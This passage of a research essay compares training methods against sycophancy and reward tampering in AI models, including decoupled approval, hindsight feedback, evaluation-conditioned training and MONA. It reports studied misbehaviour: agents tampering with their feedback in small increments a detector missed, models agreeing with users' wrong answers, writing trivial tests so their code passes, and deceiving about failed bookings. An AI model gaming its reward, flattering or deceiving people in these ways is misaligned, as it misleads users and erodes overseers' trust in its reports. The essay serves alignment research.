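The results fit that reading. The team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to annotators' comparisons, again in an 80–20 pattern, and tested how often each reward model picked the reply that people had preferred. The phrase lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and the factored model's by 1.7. An earlier method that limited information but had no split lost 4.0 points.

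The factored model seems to keep useful information. On mathematics problems like those in its training data, an assistant trained with it got 74% right, compared with 68% for one trained with the standard reward model. However, the planted-phrase test measured only the reward model, not how much an assistant trained on its scores would flatter users.

### Does a planted phrase stand for flattery?

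"Sure, here is the response:" expresses neither praise nor agreement. "Yes, you are right." does express agreement, but the user's suggested answer is always correct in the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, so the agreement is deserved. An assistant that learned to omit the phrase would be no more honest, and the test can't show whether it would still agree with users who were wrong.

The planted phrases also differ from flattery in why they correlate with approval. The researchers added the phrases themselves, so nobody preferred a reply because of them, whereas people do like flattery. A perfect account of what causes people's ratings would therefore include flattery, and a causal method can't exclude it until someone decides that it shouldn't count. Wang and colleagues make that decision when they name the feature, but the factored model has no step for making it.

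Removing flattering words may not remove the agreement, either. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and the assistant praises the user, agrees and works through the problem. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. To prevent this, the team included an instruction in the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model would associate it with the instruction, and left the instruction out after training.

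Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but most of them either did not change how often the model agreed with wrong answers or increased it. Most instructions stating that the user was correct, or telling the model to act as if they were, worked better. The same training examples had produced both praise and false agreement, yet the team could reduce one without the other.

A more realistic test would change the whole reply. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite a reply so that it validates the user's perspective and mirrors the user's language without overdoing either. The rewritten version then serves as the rejected reply in a comparison. It is closer to the tactful flattery that users tend not to notice, though a developer still has to specify the bias.

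Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of people's preference for agreement concerned valid claims. Even a reward model that detected agreement perfectly would therefore lose useful information by ignoring it, unless accuracy entered the score in some other way. Unlike a path-specific objective, this method would act on the direct arrow from reply to rating, but it would do nothing about replies that persuade without flattering.

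### Rating a reply other than the one sent

Another approach leaves the reward model as it is and asks the rater about a different reply from the one the assistant gave. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed this for agents that can tamper with their own feedback, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action. The rating covers the action's long-term value, so training doesn't need to add up later rewards.

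Suppose the action that the agent carries out adds a distortion c to the rating. Let δ(k) be the honest rating of the queried action k, and g(k) the direction in which training must move the policy to make k more likely. The average update is then proportional to:

**E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]**

The last term separates into two averages because the agent drew the actions independently. The average of g(k) is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so the distortion disappears from the average update. For example, if tampering raises every rating by one point, no queried action gains an advantage over another.

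The team tested this in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An ordinary agent tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned from ratings of its own actions, without looking ahead to later ratings, tampered in 18%. Decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same rate as an agent that could not reach its feedback, and the decoupled agent scored almost as well in the game. Most of the improvement came from rating actions one at a time. A trained network supplied the ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would cope with the task.

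Detecting and punishing tampering worked much worse. The ordinary agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

With an assistant, decoupling would mean that a user receives one reply and rates another. If the reply she received left her in a good mood, she would rate the other higher whatever it contained, so the effect would cancel out. But if it persuaded her that serious companies lose money on early orders, she would think better of any reply that assumed the same. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises its own ratings in particular, and their proof doesn't cover such actions. They suspect that decoupling could still work while these actions are rare, but haven't shown it.

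A more basic problem is that the user must read a reply to rate it. The agent in the apple game can ask about pushing a block without pushing it, but a persuasive reply can persuade anyone who reads it. Flattery in the rated reply would please the user just as much as if the assistant had sent it normally. Decoupling also loses information, because she can't report the results of following advice she never received. And if only one message in a thousand gets a heart, few users will volunteer to read and rate a second reply.

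### Rating after the consequences

Training on immediate ratings encourages an assistant to sound good. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after small Llama models were trained for immediate user satisfaction, the share of replies that made an explicitly positive claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore postponed the rating until after a simulated outcome. In their main setting, the assistant advises a shopper:

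1. The assistant can see the details of three products. A simulated shopper can't, and has to ask.
2. The shopper decides whether to buy one of them.
3. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates the result, such as whether a television has the 8K resolution that the shopper needed.
4. The shopper compares two consultations in the light of their outcomes, and training favours the better one.

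The world model's prompt can leave out the assistant's advice, so describing a television more warmly doesn't improve the simulated outcome. A reply can then no longer earn a better rating just by raising expectations, but it can still earn one by leading to a better decision. A path-specific objective, by contrast, gives a correct warning no extra credit for changing the user's beliefs. With hindsight, the warning about the courier would earn credit if the woman raised her prices and avoided a loss.

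In an online study with 200 people, Liang and colleagues compared assistants trained on immediate ratings with assistants trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements. The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Training | Immediate rating | Rating after outcome | Value of decision | Regret rate |
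|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Users rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a company relying on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that gave better advice.

This is the best test with people of any method in this area, but the outcomes were unusually easy to check because the product either met the requirement or didn't. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings couldn't show whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. The assistant in the booking experiments learned that kind of deception after a veto stopped it from lying about failed bookings.

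Flattery can still influence raters who have hindsight, because they know how the conversation went as well as how it ended. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667. The differences are small, though the training covered only shopping.

Errors in the world model can distort training even if the assistant cannot influence them. If the world model is too optimistic about new cake businesses, training will favour advice to open one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold in several stages over a long period, as those of most business plans do.

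### Labelling how suggestible the rater was

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed feedback but adds a label to each training prompt that describes the evaluator, including the flaw. After training, the developer uses a label for a stricter evaluator than any in the training data, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

In their sycophancy experiment, a user offers an answer to a one-digit addition problem and asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check it. Half of the answers are wrong. The evaluator's suggestibility, s, ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and the label expresses it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. The basic reward is:

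| Model's verdict | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are correct" | the larger of 1 and s | s |
| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

When the user is wrong, agreement earns more reward than correction only if s is above 1 (a label above 67%). Averaged over the training range, the two earn the same reward, so a model can gain by correcting users only if it sees the label and can learn when correction earns more.

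Harris and colleagues then tested the models with a label of 0%. Averaged over nine training runs, the results were:

| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The figures for the untrained model add up to 100%, so false agreement seems to be a share of all problems, not just of those where the user was wrong. If so, the untrained model accepted about 95% of wrong answers, and the models with correct labels accepted about 43% on average. That average combines six runs that learned to follow the label with three that stayed sycophantic.

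The 0% label was also fairly close to the labels used in training. At any label from 33% to 67%, correcting the user earned at least as much reward as agreeing, so the model saw many examples in which honesty was the best strategy. Ratings from users who all reward flattery would contain no such examples.

In a second, harder test of the idea, the team trained a model on political replies slanted to one side or the other, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for replies that would suit an unbiased evaluator. The model was even-handed on 64.8% of paired questions, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels recovered slightly less than half of the loss caused by the slanted data. The model that judged the replies was closely related to the one that wrote the training data, which may have affected the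 scores.

The method keeps every rating, but it requires a label for how suggestible each rater was. In the arithmetic experiment the labels were exact because the researchers had set each rater's suggestibility, s. Shuffled labels were useless, and they didn't test approximate ones. For real users, a developer could perhaps label ratings by whether the user was able to check the answer, but even that would often be a guess.

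The training also teaches the model when flattery is rewarded. In the experiment where 2% of users were gameable, the assistant used signs of gullibility to tell when flattery would work. A strict label might not outweigh a message from a user who thinks the chatbot is infallible. Harris and colleagues recognise that a model may also disregard labels that describe implausible evaluators. The wording of a label could matter too. When Wichers and colleagues replaced "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction to treat the user's answer as correct, the instruction became much less effective.

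### Counting approval only when the reply is helpful

The remaining proposal comes from Han and colleagues, whose assistant at Meta had learned to say goodbye too often. Love-optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In their training, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score replies to the prompts for hearts, and couldn't mark down an unnecessary goodbye there. They suggest optimising the heart score on the condition that the reply also scores highly for helpfulness. A simple version would be:

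**reward = heart score if helpfulness is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise**

They expected the helpfulness model to accept a goodbye at the end of a conversation and reject one in the middle. They left the idea to future work and reported no test of it.

The five replies about the cake business show why a helpfulness threshold is worth trying. Ordinary training ranked the misleading persuasion first, then the flattery, the true explanation and the honest critique. If only the critique and the explanation pass the threshold, the explanation ranks first. It still gets credit for the approval it gained by changing the user's mind, whereas a path-specific objective would remove that credit.

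However, if the misleading persuasion also passes, it wins. That could easily happen, because annotators and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes rate a convincing falsehood above a correction. The condition also doesn't limit influence among replies that pass. If two replies were equally helpful, users would favour the one with more praise, and the veto in the earlier experiments probably failed for a similar reason. A higher threshold would block more manipulation, but it would also discard approval of replies whose value only the user could recognise.

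### The missing test

A literature search found no study that trained a conversational assistant on a full path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues tested theirs in a small grid world and a simulated recommender, and Sahbane and colleagues used two simple games.

Sahbane and colleagues also tried an alternative called *shielding*, which checks each improved policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. In the game where the path-specific agent had learned nothing, the shielded agent learned to report honestly. The check could distinguish honest from deceptive influence because it had access to the truth and could go through every possible situation, which nobody can do for conversations.

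Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have since tested a related method on language models in *MONA*, which has the same first author as the path-specific proposal. They trained agents to maximise only the reward for the current step. An overseer predicts how useful the step will be later, but what actually happens afterwards doesn't affect the reward. They proved that this removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards.

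In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Training with MONA produced better programs, as measured by separate, high-quality tests. But an agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee.

For an assistant, MONA could remove the incentive to encourage a user to smoke now so that the user gives better ratings later in the conversation. It wouldn't change the incentive to flatter a user who is about to rate the current reply. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA can't solve this single-reply sycophancy, and that the agent can still gain by manipulating whoever gives the approval.

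### The methods compared

| Method | Link it breaks | Knowledge required | Information lost | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a named feature | From flattery to score | Which feature to ignore | Deserved agreement | Prompts with a planted phrase in all 50 replies fell from 93% to 20% |
| Factored reward model | From irrelevant features to score | No named feature, but a way to tell bad reasons from good ones | Unclear; overall accuracy rose | A planted phrase cost 1.7 points of accuracy instead of 11.4 |
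| Decoupled approval | From the reply sent to its own rating | Ratings of replies not sent | Experience of acting on the rated reply | Tampering in a game fell from 18% to 6% |
| Hindsight feedback | From expected outcome to rating | What follows from the user's decision | Little, if the simulated outcome is accurate | In a study of 200 people, regret was 23% instead of 64% |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | From the rater's suggestibility to the assistant's behaviour in use | How suggestible each rater was | None by design | False agreement on sums was 22% instead of 48% |
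| Approval conditional on helpfulness | From approval to reward, for unhelpful replies | A reliable helpfulness score | Approval of useful replies that score low | None |
| MONA | From the current reply to later rewards | The future usefulness of each step | Good strategies the overseer can't foresee | A language model stopped writing trivial tests for its own code |
| Path-specific objective | From reply to rating through the rater's state | The rater's default state | Credit for teaching and warning | Toy games and a simulated recommender |
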